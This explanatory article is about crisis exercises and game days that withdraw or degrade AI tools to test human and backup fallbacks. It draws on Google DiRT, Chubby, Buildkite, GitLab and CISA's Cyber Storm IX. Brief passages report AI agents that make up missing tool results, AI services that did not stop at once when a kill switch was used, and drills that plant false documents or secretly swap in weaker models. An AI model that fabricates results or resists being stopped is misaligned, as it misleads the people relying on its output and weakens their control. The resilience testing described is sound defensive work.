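# Crisis exercises that withdraw AI tools to test fallback capacity

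## What an exercise without AI tests

In a crisis exercise, the people who would handle an emergency respond to an invented one, so that they can find weak points before a real one happens. Governments, hospitals, banks and armed forces all hold these exercises. Many of these organisations now use artificial intelligence for part of their work, and an exercise can include a point when the AI becomes unavailable, or when the players can no longer trust it, to test what they can still do.

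In an invented example, a county's emergency operations centre receives about 240 reports an hour by phone, text message and web form on the night of a flood. An AI assistant reads each one, removes duplicates, marks those where lives are at risk and passes them to the fire service, the ambulances or the roads department, while two duty officers look over its choices. Two hours into the flood, the assistant stops working. The officers start reading the reports themselves, but together they get through 90 an hour. That leaves another 150 unread every hour, any of which may come from people in danger. Nobody in the room knows whether the officers will still manage 90 at four in the morning, or who has the authority to call in more readers. An exercise without the assistant can help the centre find out before a real flood.

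### How exercises work

The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US federal doctrine on exercises, separates exercises in which people discuss a response from those in which they carry it out. The best-known discussion exercise is the tabletop, in which a facilitator presents a scenario and the players say what they would do, with no penalty for a bad answer. A tabletop about the flood could reveal that the county has no plan for losing its AI assistant, or that two departments each expect the other to supply extra staff to read reports. It could not show how many reports an officer can sort in an hour, because the players only talk about the work.

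For that, the county needs a functional exercise, in which people carry out their real roles in real time against a simulated event. Organisers usually only simulate the movement of crews and equipment, whereas a full-scale exercise sends them out. A functional exercise is probably enough where the AI does desk work, because staff can take over its reading and deciding at their own desks. Cyber defence also uses live-fire exercises, in which defenders protect running systems against real attacks by an opposing team.

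Organisers script all this beforehand as a timeline. An inject is a scripted event that they feed into play to force a response, such as a call from an actor playing the mayor or a false news bulletin. Under the federal doctrine, each timeline entry lists the time, recipient, message, expected response and objective. The control cell, the organisers who run the exercise, releases the injects and can stop play. Under the doctrine, planners should also prepare a way to halt or cancel the exercise so that it never interferes with a real emergency. Evaluators watch the players and compare their actions with the plans. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report on what the exercise found and what should change.

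A withdrawal inject makes the players' AI assistance unavailable or untrustworthy. In the flood exercise, the control cell might block the assistant's account at 20:00 and record that it expects the shift leader to order manual sorting within ten minutes.

### Noticing, switching and working

The county wants to know its fallback capacity, which is the amount and quality of work a team can sustain by other means once its AI tools are gone. Here the amount is 90 reports an hour, and the quality is the share of reports that the officers send to the right place. Duration matters as much as either, because two people can keep up a pace for an hour that they cannot keep up all night. Organisers can express the result as a ratio of correct output without AI to correct output with it, but the ratio alone does not show whether the flood response still works. To judge that, they need to set a minimum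 service level before the exercise, meaning the least output the function needs to do its job. The county might decide that an officer must read every report of a trapped person within ten minutes. Hand sorting could then handle less than half the usual volume and still pass, if a quick first look catches the urgent reports.

Sorting well by hand doesn't help if a team takes an hour to start. An exercise can therefore also time how long staff take to notice that something is wrong and how long they then take to switch to sorting by hand.

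Noticing a failure can be hard because a blank screen does not show its cause. After a week of connectivity failures in the United States, Brest (2026) reported in *Former acting head of CISA explains recent disruptions* on how an outage and an attack can look the same while they are happening. Duty officers can wait out a ten-minute supplier fault, but if an intruder is in the system, they should stop relying on everything the assistant sorted that evening.

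Switching to the fallback requires someone with the authority to abandon the AI, a procedure that people can find, and an AI system that stops when told to. Leach (2026), in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, writes that several corporate security chiefs tested a "kill switch" and found that certain AI services did not stop at once, so staff had to isolate them step by step. The account is secondhand, and Leach, an officer of the Cloud Security Alliance, wrote the article with contributions from Rubrik, a company that sells data recovery, but this is the sort of fault that only a test reveals.

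Working without the AI tools depends on people, skill and time. Staff may have lost skills through lack of practice, a risk known as deskilling that studies of pilots and doctors address directly. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations often expect the old abilities to return by themselves once an AI system is gone, when they may lack skilled staff, unwritten know-how and the confidence to decide without a machine. The paper is conceptual and reports no new measurements. Time is easier to overlook. According to MITRE's *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War* (2025), many contingency plans assume an isolated event and leave out sustained outages and shortages. A twenty-minute withdrawal can test whether staff can find the paper forms, but it takes one that runs through a change of shift to test whether the second team can use them.

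### Unavailable and untrustworthy AI

The assistant in the flood stopped answering, but it could instead have kept answering and started to get things wrong. AI is unavailable when its help visibly stops, through an outage, a block or an order to stop using it. It is untrustworthy when it keeps answering but may be wrong or tampered with, so the players must notice and decide whether to go on using it.

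In *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, treats wrong answers from a system that is still running as the characteristic way for AI to fail. Shelby gives the example of a bank's credit model that scores every application on time but becomes less accurate as the bank moves into a new group of customers. Monitoring that checks only whether the service responds does not detect the problem. Shelby recommends deciding in advance how wrong a model may be before the bank treats it as having failed, and regularly checking its answers against cases with known results.

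An AI tool that gives wrong output sets a crisis team back more than a tool that stops working. Suppose that a flood assistant starts misrouting reports and the officers catch it after 40 minutes, when it has sorted 160 reports. They cannot tell which are wrong, so they have to reread them all. At 90 an hour, that takes about an hour and three quarters, during which more than 400 new reports arrive. If the assistant had stopped working instead, the officers would have started on the new reports at once. They may also take a long time to notice the errors, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias.

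Organisers also have to choose whether to tell the players beforehand. The choice changes what the exercise can measure.

| Withdrawal inject | Noticing | Switching | Working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable AI, announced | Not tested | Hardly tested; players can prepare | Tested |
| Unavailable AI, unannounced | Tested lightly; the stop is visible, its cause is not | Tested | Tested |
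| Untrustworthy AI, announced | Tested in part; players know to look | Tested | Tested |
| Untrustworthy AI, unannounced | Tested in full | Tested if players notice | Tested only if players switch |

In the bottom row's test, if nobody notices the assistant's errors, the exercise ends with no information about how well the team works by hand. The federal doctrine addresses this with a contingency inject, which the control cell releases when players miss an expected action. For example, an actor playing an ambulance driver could ring to ask why the crew is standing outside an empty house. The evaluators record that the team failed to notice unaided, and the test continues. The organisers also need to know the right answer for every report the assistant gets wrong, so they can tell a good catch from a false alarm.

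Unannounced withdrawal also has a weakness, because players who know they are in an exercise may assume that a broken tool is a fault in the organisers' equipment and wait for a repair. Evaluators would then mistake this waiting for slowness in switching to a fallback. A reasonable compromise is to warn players that any of their tools may fail or mislead them at some point in the day, without giving a time. The warning makes players more watchful than they would be on an ordinary night, so the time they take to notice a failure should be treated as a favourable case.

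### Why a crisis is the worst time to lose AI

On an ordinary day, an office that loses its AI assistant can postpone work, borrow staff from a neighbouring office or use another product. A crisis increases the workload, and the event that disables the assistant can also remove those options.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper of 3 December, point out that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, transport and communications, while AI itself depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A flood or an attack on the grid can therefore both create an emergency and disable the AI tools for handling it. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that, because AI is now embedded in federal and defence systems, an interruption inside a data centre could set off failures elsewhere.

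Another reason is that a small number of firms supply the leading models, and those firms run on even fewer clouds. Shelby compares the result to a monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy the whole crop. A fault in a widely used model affects all its users at once, and no user can tell how many others depend on the same model. Backups may not help because, as Leach warns, two products that look independent may rely on the same model or cloud. In the flood, the county's assistant, mapping tool and translation service could all fail together, and so could the assistant in the neighbouring county, whose staff were supposed to come and help.

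AI may also perform worse in a crisis without any outage. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems can handle the kinds of uncertainty represented in their training data, but perform poorly in cascading failures and crisis conditions that go beyond it. They write about AI in physical infrastructure, so applying this to an assistant that reads text is an inference. If it holds, AI is more likely to be untrustworthy in a crisis, when staff have the least time to check its output.

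An exercise that removes only the AI assistant, and leaves maps, email and neighbours available, will make fallback capacity look better than it is. Organisers should find out which other tools share a model, cloud or supplier with the assistant, and withdraw those too.

### The case for taking the AI away

Shelby gives the most exact argument for such tests. Companies routinely name human oversight as their protection against AI failure, but Shelby argues that it protects them only if the human route has staff who can still do the job without the AI and who practise it often enough. Where a company has let the old process wither, the fallback is "fictional", even if the risk register lists it. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank puts an AI assistant in front of its customer contact centre, which is safe as long as the human centre could absorb the calls. The bank may be tempted to shrink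 the centre because the assistant performs so well, and nothing visible happens when the centre becomes too small to serve as a fallback, but a test with the assistant switched off would show the shortfall.

Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, recalls that COVID-19 put 24 million people in the United States out of work in spring 2020. States had to bring back retired programmers to keep unemployment benefits going out, because the systems used COBOL, an old computer language that few people still learned. Schools had stopped training new COBOL programmers even though no machine had replaced them. Price expects similar shortages if employers assume that permanent automation is close and let training lapse, and proposes a reserve force of critical workers. Shared failure can also occur among people, as when many states needed the same retirees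 in the same weeks.

Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour, leaving people fewer opportunities to step in while something is going wrong, and they want safeguards in place before changing course becomes too costly. Militaries already routinely plan to isolate systems and work manually, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Why Protecting Critical Infrastructure Security Requires a Military Mindset*.

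A serious objection is that if an AI system does a job far better than people ever did, keeping people in practice may be poor value, and the money might buy more safety if spent on a contract with a second AI supplier. Shelby's scheme allows for this by separating AI that a firm can replace with another model, AI whose loss sends the firm back to a manual process or simple rules, and AI with no fallback. For the replaceable kind, the exercise should test the change of supplier. The objection is weakest where a crisis is likely to take out both suppliers together, and each organisation has to check whether that applies to it.

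Another advantage of withdrawal injects is that planners don't have to predict what would make the AI tools unavailable. A team that can sort reports by hand can do so whether it lost its AI assistant to a storm, a hacker or a court order. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) criticise governments for ranking risks by likelihood and preparing for those at the top of the list. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19.

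### How much direct evidence exists

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have published an account of a national exercise in which the organisers took away the responders' AI. Such an exercise may have taken place, since agencies do not release every after-action report. When recent exercises include AI, the attacker can be the one using it. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a tabletop exercise in which members of the US Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

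Planning research has not filled the gap. Mengesha and colleagues find that work on AI crises addresses single threats or hand-picked scenarios. Their own pilot covers 13 of 65 government capabilities, and its ratings are the research team's judgments, with at most two for each capability. They distinguish capability, what a government needs to be able to do, from capacity, how much of that ability it has, and leave the audit of capacity to future work. Withdrawing AI tools during an exercise would be one way to carry out part of that audit.

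Shelby's cases are also illustrations, so the measurements come from similar situations: cyber and banking simulations, pilots and doctors working without their automation, experiments in which AI help stops or is wrong, and real outages. Software engineers use the closest method, because they deliberately switch off their own working systems.

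## Planned outages at Google and game days for AI services

In the early 2000s, Amazon began cutting the power to its own data centres to find out what would break. Jesse Robbins, a trained firefighter, designed the sessions, which Amazon called GameDay. Other web companies adopted the practice and the name. A game day is now any scheduled session in which engineers cause a failure in their own system and run their normal incident response.

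### Amazon, Netflix and Google

Robbins first told the whole company that a data centre would go down sometime in the next few months, but not which one or exactly when. Staff had that time to fix whatever depended on a single building. Then Robbins's team powered the building off without further notice and let the systems fail. For one exercise, Robbins scripted a simulated fire minute by minute, and the organisers phoned operations staff, posing as facilities workers, to report it. The exercises revealed some faults that could hardly have been found any other way, such as monitoring tools that shut down along with the machines they monitored.

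Netflix made failures routine with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random while the service is running, so engineers have to build software that copes with the loss of any one server. Its engineers reasoned that the more often a failure happens, the less likely it is to provoke a wrong response. A larger tool, Chaos Gorilla, disables a whole availability zone, a group of data centres that a cloud company keeps separate from its others. It did so much damage that engineers at first ran it by hand. Causing failures on purpose in this controlled way is now called chaos engineering.

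Google's reliability engineers founded its Disaster Recovery Testing programme, or DiRT, in 2006 to expose risks that nobody had accounted for, according to *Google DiRT*. The annual main event runs around the clock for three or four days. *Weathering the Unexpected*, a 2012 article from inside the company, describes how testers break live systems and bar key staff, experts and managers from taking part. They have put a whole team out of contact for 72 hours to see whether others could work around it. People are exhausted by the third day, and the organisers treat this as part of the test because in a real emergency there may be nobody to take over at the end of a shift.

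In one exercise, testers simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, by disconnecting the campus and shutting down a data centre that ran many internal systems. Some teams moved their services to their office workstations, but this fallback failed because the campus was disconnected. The shutdown also broke the login systems and locked most teams out of their workstations. An approvals system switched to another site, but every approver was in Mountain View and out of reach, and nobody else had the authority to appoint new ones. If the testers had shut down only the data centre, they would probably have recorded the move to the workstations as a success.

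The same tests also showed how well people and procedures performed. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found the plan, but the conference line held only 40 callers. At a data centre that had to run on generators, staff did not know where to find the procedure for emergency spending, and one employee offered to put a six-figure diesel bill on a personal credit card.

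Google's staff file reports on faulty procedures as well as faulty code. The organisers spend a couple of weeks turning about a thousand issues into a list of repairs, and can close 80 to 85 per cent of them with little effort of their own. *Failure Is Not an Option* (2015), a set of workshop notes on the programme, lists failure as the measure of success. If everything goes well, the organisers should review the test's design.

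### The service that failed too rarely

The nearest precedent for taking away an AI tool comes from Chubby, a Google lock service that worked too well. When copies of a program run on different machines, they have to agree on which one is in charge, and Chubby settles this by granting one of them a lock. Other systems also use it to store small files and to find each other. Google runs many installations of Chubby. The global one keeps its five copies in widely separated parts of the world, so it almost always stays up.

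*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (2006) describes how developers at Google rarely thought about failure and treated Chubby as though it would always be available. One team built a system of hundreds of machines that went into recovery for tens of minutes whenever Chubby elected a new master, the copy that answers requests. In a typical installation, the election took about 14 seconds. As precautions, Google's engineers at the time reviewed each team's plans for using Chubby, supplied code that shielded programs from short outages, and looked for ways after every real outage to make other systems less sensitive to the next one.

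Despite the precautions, failures of the global installation kept causing outages that Google's users could see, and they were so rare that teams kept adding dependencies on it. So Google began taking global Chubby down on purpose. It tries to make sure that the service meets its service level objective, a target for how much of the time it should work, without going far beyond it. Engineers cause an outage in any quarter when real failures have not already pushed availability below the target. For example, a target of 99.99 per cent would allow about 13 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter, so a 15-minute accidental outage would make a planned one unnecessary.

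Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's handbook on reliability, explains that Google plans outages because users come to rely on the performance they actually get, whatever the company promised. If developers write a program that cannot run without Chubby, a planned outage exposes the dependency soon afterward, probably while they still remember how they added it. The chapter treats fault injection, in which engineers cause a failure to see how a system responds, as having a different purpose, though it can also correct users' expectations.

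A county could copy the rule for the AI assistant on its flood desk. It might require the desk to work without the assistant for four hours every quarter, count any real outage towards the four hours, and switch the assistant off on a quiet day for the remaining time. Managers would not have to argue for each test. The most reliable tools would get the most planned outages, which makes sense because staff whose assistant fails every week already get practice working without it.

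The comparison is limited because people lose skills they do not use, whereas a repaired program can handle later outages without practice. A county would therefore need outages long enough to give officers practice as well as reveal problems. Chubby's outages are also easy to notice because programs get no answer, so they are a precedent for unavailable AI but a much weaker one for untrustworthy AI. Google's account gives no count of the dependencies that the outages exposed, or of accidents before and after, so the evidence that the rule works is the judgment of the engineers who run it.

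### The method step by step

Engineers describe a chaos test as an experiment. On the flood desk, it could run as follows.

1. Put normal behaviour into numbers and predict that it will hold. The county might predict that, with the assistant off, the officers will still read 95 per cent of reports of trapped people within ten minutes. Google advises engineers to write down how they will take each measurement, and to look at the slowest cases as well as the average. In its example a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but one in twenty takes 20 times as long.
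2. Choose one fault and decide exactly how to cause it. The control cell might block the assistant's account.
3. Limit the damage, which engineers call the blast radius. The county can use recorded reports from an earlier flood, or take the assistant away from one desk and leave it running for the others.
4. Set a stop condition, with a quick way to undo the fault. The control cell might restore the assistant if a real emergency begins, or if an urgent report has waited 15 minutes.
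5. Cause the fault and compare the result with the prediction.
6. Repair what broke, whether it was software, a procedure or a staffing plan.
7. Cause the same fault again to check the repair, and only then try a larger one.

Recorded reports are safer than live ones, but they make the test less realistic. Google's engineers accept the same trade-off when they try a new test in an isolated copy of a system, because the copy's settings may differ from the real system's.

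Several of Google's other rules would suit an exercise that affects the public. Specialists from different departments review every test beforehand, and a command centre monitors all the tests and reverses any that gets out of control. Organisers label their messages clearly so that staff can tell a test from a real incident. Google learned why this matters when it shut down a facility that turned out to house its paging system. Thousands of alerts piled up and reached staff all at once when the test ended, and staff had no way to tell which were real.

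Google also lets owners who already know that their service would fail a test record it as failed and keep it out, because an outage would hurt users without teaching anyone anything. Owners may record a pass only after taking the test. An ambulance service that knows it cannot work without its AI could do the same and spend the exercise day building a fallback.

*Game Days for Agents*, a commentary on testing AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, recommends one kind of failure per session, because when everything is broken nobody can tell which gap caused which mistake. An exercise can follow this advice and still withdraw every tool that shares a supplier with the assistant, if one kind of failure means one cause. Google's earthquake exercise had a single cause, and the testers removed the campus along with the data centre. For the flood desk, the cause could be the loss of one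 cloud company, and the control cell would then block the assistant, the maps and the translation service together.

The last step, repeating the fault, is harder with AI. Ordinary software usually fails in the same way when engineers cause the same fault twice. According to *Game Days for Agents*, an AI agent that gets an error from one of its tools may try again, pick another tool, or make up the missing result, and it may do something different each time. A repair that fixes one response may do nothing for the others. The commentary reports no cases of its own, but it seems right that organisers should cause the fault several times and judge whether staff and monitoring tools catch the problem in whatever form it takes.

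### Game days on AI services

In *Fault-injecting our LLM provider to trust Bifrost fallbacks*, Nguyen describes a game day at Buildkite, a company that makes tools for testing and releasing software. One of its services uses an OpenAI model to read the log of a failed test and write a one-paragraph summary for engineers. The requests pass through a gateway, a program that chooses which AI provider gets each one. Nguyen had set the gateway to switch to an Anthropic model if OpenAI failed. For 45 minutes, with the team's knowledge, Nguyen ran a tool between the gateway and OpenAI that could make the replies fail or arrive late.

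| Fault | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI refuses every request as over the limit | The gateway switched to Anthropic's model | None needed |
| OpenAI returns errors on half of the requests | The gateway kept retrying OpenAI before switching, and the slowest 5 per cent of summaries took about 18 seconds or more | A cap on retries |
| OpenAI takes 30 seconds to reply, with no errors | A slow reply did not count as a failure, so requests waited | A time limit, after which a slow reply counts as a failure |

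The article reads like an advertisement for Bifrost, the gateway, so its claim that no summary failed after the repairs deserves little weight. The faults it reports are more credible, because Nguyen attributes them to mistakes in setting up the gateway. The slow replies are the most useful finding for crisis exercises. A flood assistant that takes ten minutes over each report is as useless as one that has stopped, but it shows no error message, and there may be no agreed limit on how long a reply can take. Nguyen also found a prompt, the written instructions for the model, that relied on OpenAI's formatting and so did not suit the backup.

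A gateway can also become the weak point. *We made our LLM gateway a single point of failure*, another account from Buildkite that features the same product, describes a gateway in front of about 40 internal services. The company had added it to protect them from outages at AI providers, but a game day showed that all of them would go down if the gateway failed. The company fixed this by running two copies. A county that sends every AI tool through one login page or one network connection has the same problem.

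GitLab, which hosts software projects and sells an AI assistant for programmers, publishes many of its internal working records. There is less reason to discount these records because staff wrote them for colleagues. According to GitLab's *Multi-region support for AI Gateway*, testers reported in April 2024 that the gateway returned no error when Vertex AI, the Google service that ran the model, was unavailable. Code suggestions stopped arriving. The testers reported this days before GitLab planned to extend the new set-up to its customers.

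In November of that year, the company's AI chat failed in its test environment, and two people searched the manual for instructions on switching to another provider. According to GitLab's *[Corrective Action] Document provider failover strategy for Anthropic-on-Vertex to Anthropic*, they switched quickly, but only through "tribal knowledge". The manual now includes the procedure. GitLab's *AI Gateway* runbook lists two to five minutes for a manual switch, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for a normal software update.

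Switching quickly to a backup does not help if the backup is too small. GitLab's code completion runs mainly on one company's servers, with Vertex AI as the alternative. GitLab warns its operators that Vertex AI accepts at most 2.2 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute in each region, while European demand peaks at about 5.4 million. The backup can handle about 40 per cent of that peak, close to the share of reports that the two flood officers can sort by hand. Operators who sent all the traffic there at a busy hour would cause new errors.

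In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night* describes a rehearsal that Kondratiuk ran the next morning. Kondratiuk's most important daily use of AI was breaking a software specification into smaller jobs, and the rehearsal moved that task to another company's model. The prompt had worked well on the original model but produced vague, unstructured output on the backup, and rewriting it took 20 minutes. A step that should have fetched current data failed without warning, so the result looked plausible but was based on old data. This was one person and one run, but it shows that a fallback can respond and still give unreliable results. Tests of a backup model need to check its answers as well as whether it responds.

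*Game Days for Agents* proposes a drill for this danger, in which the organisers secretly switch an AI system to a weaker model and see who notices. The worst outcome is that quality drops and no measurement changes. The commentary also suggests planting a false document among an AI system's sources. Staff can usually delete the document, but often cannot say which of thousands of earlier answers relied on it. The flood officers who have to reread every report the assistant sorted would have the same problem. Another drill measures how quickly the people responsible can stop the AI, and whether the stop affects tasks already under way or only new ones.

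### A second model or people

A second AI supplier is probably a better investment than manual practice for an outage at one provider. ZenBusiness' *Mitigating LLM Outages* reports that when Google's Gemini models failed on 29 September 2025, ZenBusiness engineers first suspected a change of their own. They then checked Google's status page and sent every request to an OpenAI model instead, which stopped the errors. The new model answered more slowly, and nobody had tested the prompts on it, but no team of people could have taken over that work in minutes.

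People may be too slow to switch to a fallback. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) considers a service that may be down for 53 minutes a year. Subtracting the outages caused by other systems leaves about 17 minutes for staff to detect and end each failure. Getting an engineer to start work takes five of those minutes, so the article recommends automatic switching wherever possible.

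The same article explains why a second model is not enough. In theory, if one copy of some data is available 99.9 per cent of the time, three copies together reach 99.9999999 per cent, provided that their failures are unrelated. Real failures are always partly related, since a network fault can hit many copies at once, so the true figure is nowhere near as high. Suppose that a main model and a backup are each down for 0.1 per cent of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, they are down together for about half a minute a year. If half of each model's downtime comes from a cloud company that serves both, they are down together for more than four hours a year.

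The protection a second model gives therefore depends on what it shares with the main one. GitLab's runbook gives examples in which the same Claude model runs on Google's cloud, on Amazon's and at Anthropic. This protects against the failure of one host, but a flaw in the model would appear on all three. Salesforce describes automatic switching for its AI agents that has the same gap, because so far it covers only OpenAI's models, either from OpenAI or through Microsoft's cloud.

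| What goes wrong | Same model on another host | Another company's model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host fails | Works, up to its capacity | Works, if staff have tested the prompts | Work, at lower volume |
| A shared cloud fails | Works only if the host is on a different cloud | Works only if it runs on a different cloud | Work, if phones and power do |
| The model has a flaw | Fails | Works, unless it has the same flaw | Work, if they notice the flaw |
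| An order removes one company's models | Fails | Works | Work |
| An order removes several companies' models | Fails | Fails if the order covers it | Work |

The June 2026 order fits the fourth row. A team that kept Mythos 5 as its backup for Fable 5 lost both on the same day, while Kondratiuk's other supplier was still available. In the second and third rows, a backup model helps only if the buyer has checked what it depends on, and many buyers cannot find that out. In the last row, no second model helps, however good it is.

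The people in the last column also need testing, as Google found when its approvers could not be reached. A crisis exercise can test both fallbacks. The control cell blocks the main model and times the switch to the backup, then blocks the backup an hour later and records how much the officers can do by hand. If the team passes the first part and fails the second, managers know that they are covered for an outage at one supplier but not for the loss of a shared cloud, and can decide whether to pay for that extra protection.

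Engineering game days provide little evidence on the second part, because in these accounts engineers worked to keep an automated service running and nobody measured how well a person did the AI's work. At Buildkite, the summaries continued and no engineer had to read 4,000 lines of log under time pressure. John Allspaw, an engineer who ran game days at Etsy, has a blog called Kitchen Soap. A 2011 post there says that game days build confidence but do not really put people under the mental load of a real failure, when they have to make sense of something unfamiliar.

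## Cyber Storm, a national exercise without a score

A game day usually tests one company. In a national crisis, hundreds of organisations may lose the same tools on the same day and need help from each other and from the government. The United States practises for this in Cyber Storm, an exercise organised by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps companies and civilian government defend essential services against cyberattack. Afterwards CISA publishes what the participants learned but does not grade them.

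The first Cyber Storm, in February 2006, involved more than 115 organisations, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm*, a history of the early editions. The exercises have run only roughly every two years, although CISA describes the series as biennial. The third took place in September 2010, the fourth was a set of 15 smaller exercises, and the fifth took place in March 2016. The ninth, in April 2024, is the latest with public findings.

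### Three days in April 2024

More than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations took part in the ninth Cyber Storm exercise, which lasted three days. CISA's after-action report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), lists more than 100 private companies, 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states (some only as observers) and 11 partner countries. The players included customer care staff, security engineers, lawyers, press officers and senior leaders. The exercise focused on food and agriculture, and 30 private organisations from that sector took part.

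In the scenario, an invented group called the NS9 Snakes broke into organisations' cloud accounts. The group exploited flaws in how the organisations wrote software and their poor control over who could log in and what each account could do. HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, a reprint of CISA's announcement of the next edition, describes how, in the simulation, food moved more slowly from factories to shops, payments failed at grocers, and media reports of delays and errors confused the public.

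Players stayed at their normal workplaces. The control cell, at CISA's headquarters in Virginia, sent them injects describing what the attack had done to their organisation, and they responded as their own plans required. CISA (2022) told organisations in a planning flyer that the exercise would involve no actual attacks. It also never touches live systems, so the losses are simulated. A player who reads that the email system has failed can still open it and has to pretend otherwise. Google's testers actually disconnected the Mountain View campus and found that the workstations were useless as a fallback. Players in a simulated loss would discover such a problem only if one of them happened to think of it.

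Preparation took about 18 months and five large meetings. In December 2023, four months before the exercise, about 250 people met to settle the main scenario and write the timeline of injects. Anyone who wants a future Cyber Storm to include an inject that withdraws AI tools would probably need to propose one before this timeline meeting. At the last meeting, in March, planners reviewed the timing of the injects and the actions they expected from players. CISA therefore had a list of expected actions and could have counted how many organisations took them, but the public report contains no such count.

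### Findings that bear on fallback

CISA published eight findings. Six are about how organisations report incidents, share information and work together, one is about cloud security, and one is about organisations' internal plans. The report does not mention AI, but several of its observations would apply to an organisation that had lost its AI tools.

Some organisations found that their main method of communication failed during the incident and that they had no documented backup, which slowed coordination. Participants recommended a plan with four levels: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The flood desk could have a similar plan for sorting reports. Its primary method would be the AI assistant, its alternate another company's model, and its contingency the two officers sorting by hand. If that was too slow, the emergency method could be to read only the reports that mention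 trapped people. An exercise could then test each level in turn to find the point at which the desk can no longer cope.

Organisations in every sector also found that they depended on a few individuals. Some had new staff in critical positions such as the help desk, and others lacked an experienced person to lead the response or an expert on the affected system. If an AI assistant normally compensates for a new employee's inexperience, withdrawing it would expose the same weakness more sharply.

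Most participants had not studied their cloud contracts in depth before the exercise. Several learned only during it how long recovering a locked account could take and which documents they would have to supply. Organizations could be surprised by the same kinds of terms in a contract with an AI supplier, and a tabletop exercise is an inexpensive way to find them.

Many customers were also surprised by how little a cloud company can see of what they store on its machines. The company may therefore be unable to tell a customer which data an intruder could have reached. An AI supplier might likewise know that someone tampered with its model for six hours without knowing which of the flood desk's reports the model had misrouted. The desk could then only work out which crews to redirect from its own records.

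### How CISA arrives at a finding

CISA drew on observers' records of play, participant questionnaires, and debriefings held soon after the exercise and at a later after-action meeting. Some findings also came from the months of planning. Participants offered the recommendations listed under each finding.

This method is good at finding gaps in preparation. If a company has no list of people to call, someone will notice when the list is needed and will probably mention it in a debriefing. CISA promises participants a "no-fault learning environment", which makes such admissions easier. The after-action report names the companies that took part, including JPMorgan Chase and Hershey, but does not link any of them to a mistake. Without that protection, many companies might send only their best people or stay away.

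The method is much weaker at showing how well people performed. CISA writes that "some", "many" or "several" organisations had a problem, but almost never gives a number. A finding that some organisations struggled to sort alerts by hand would not help a county judge whether 90 reports an hour is a good rate. It would also be hard to tell whether the country had improved by the next edition, because "some" could mean five organisations in one report and fifty in the other.

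During the exercise, staff from cloud companies sat in a simulation cell, a group that plays the outside organisations that players may contact, and waited for customers to ask for help. They received considerably fewer inquiries than the organisers had expected. CISA took this as a sign that organisations are slow to contact their cloud company, but it also noted that some players had not yet discovered the cloud intrusion when the exercise ended, and that others may have been able to manage by themselves. To tell which teams were coping and which had not noticed the intrusion, observers would have needed to record when each organisation discovered it.

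Questionnaires would miss untrustworthy AI for a similar reason, because a team that never notices its assistant's wrong answers will report that everything went well.

The only score in the after-action report is for the simulated attack, not the response to it. CISA and other agencies rated the attack "High" on the National Cyber Incident Scoring System, which estimates how much risk an incident poses. A group of agencies that the White House convenes thought it was large enough to be "Severe". Some important agencies did not contribute because they lacked the resources, which CISA regarded as a significant concern for a real emergency. The exercise also ended before players could see the full activation of the group that would coordinate the federal response. If a national exercise withdrew AI tools late on the third day, it could likewise end after teams had switched to their fallback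 but before they had done much work with it.

### The four-step rating

CISA drew on the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, the US federal doctrine for exercises, to plan, run and evaluate Cyber Storm IX. Under that doctrine, evaluators can give performance on each tested capability one of four ratings. The published report on Cyber Storm IX includes no such ratings, although CISA may have used them privately.

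The examples below apply the ratings to the flood desk after it loses its assistant. The desk's objective is the minimum service level, which requires an officer to read every report of a trapped person within ten minutes.

| Rating | Meaning | At the flood desk |
|---|---|---|
| Performed without challenges | The team achieved the objective without harming other work, adding to safety risks or breaking its own plans | Officers read every such report in time, and the rest of the centre works normally |
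| Performed with some challenges | The same, but evaluators saw ways to work better or faster | Officers read them in time, after losing four minutes looking for the paper forms |
| Performed with major challenges | The team achieved the objective but harmed other work, added to safety risks or broke its plans | Officers read them in time, but only because two call-takers left the phones to help |
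| Unable to be performed | The team did not achieve the objective | Three reports of trapped people wait for more than ten minutes |

The team achieves its objective in the first three rows, so the line between the third and fourth rows is the most important. Its position depends on how the organisers word the objective. If they ask only whether the desk switched to manual sorting, the officers in the last row would pass, because they did switch. A minimum service level gives the organisers a definite standard to measure against.

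The rating also doesn't show how close a team came to failing. Two desks could both earn the top rating even if one had time to spare and the other would have failed had the river risen another half metre. The live-fire exercise Locked Shields gives teams points instead, and an exercise can also count correct output directly. The four-step rating would still be more informative than "some organisations", because CISA could count the results. It could report, for example, that 41 of 60 organisations achieved the objective without their AI tools, and name none of them.

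In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu argues that shared exercise criteria could help agencies and the operators of essential services prove that they can act together on warnings of an attack. Hsu adds that a completed assessment cannot establish whether today's defences and response procedures will work together. An organisation can pass a review of its written fallback plan and lose its last experienced analyst in the same year.

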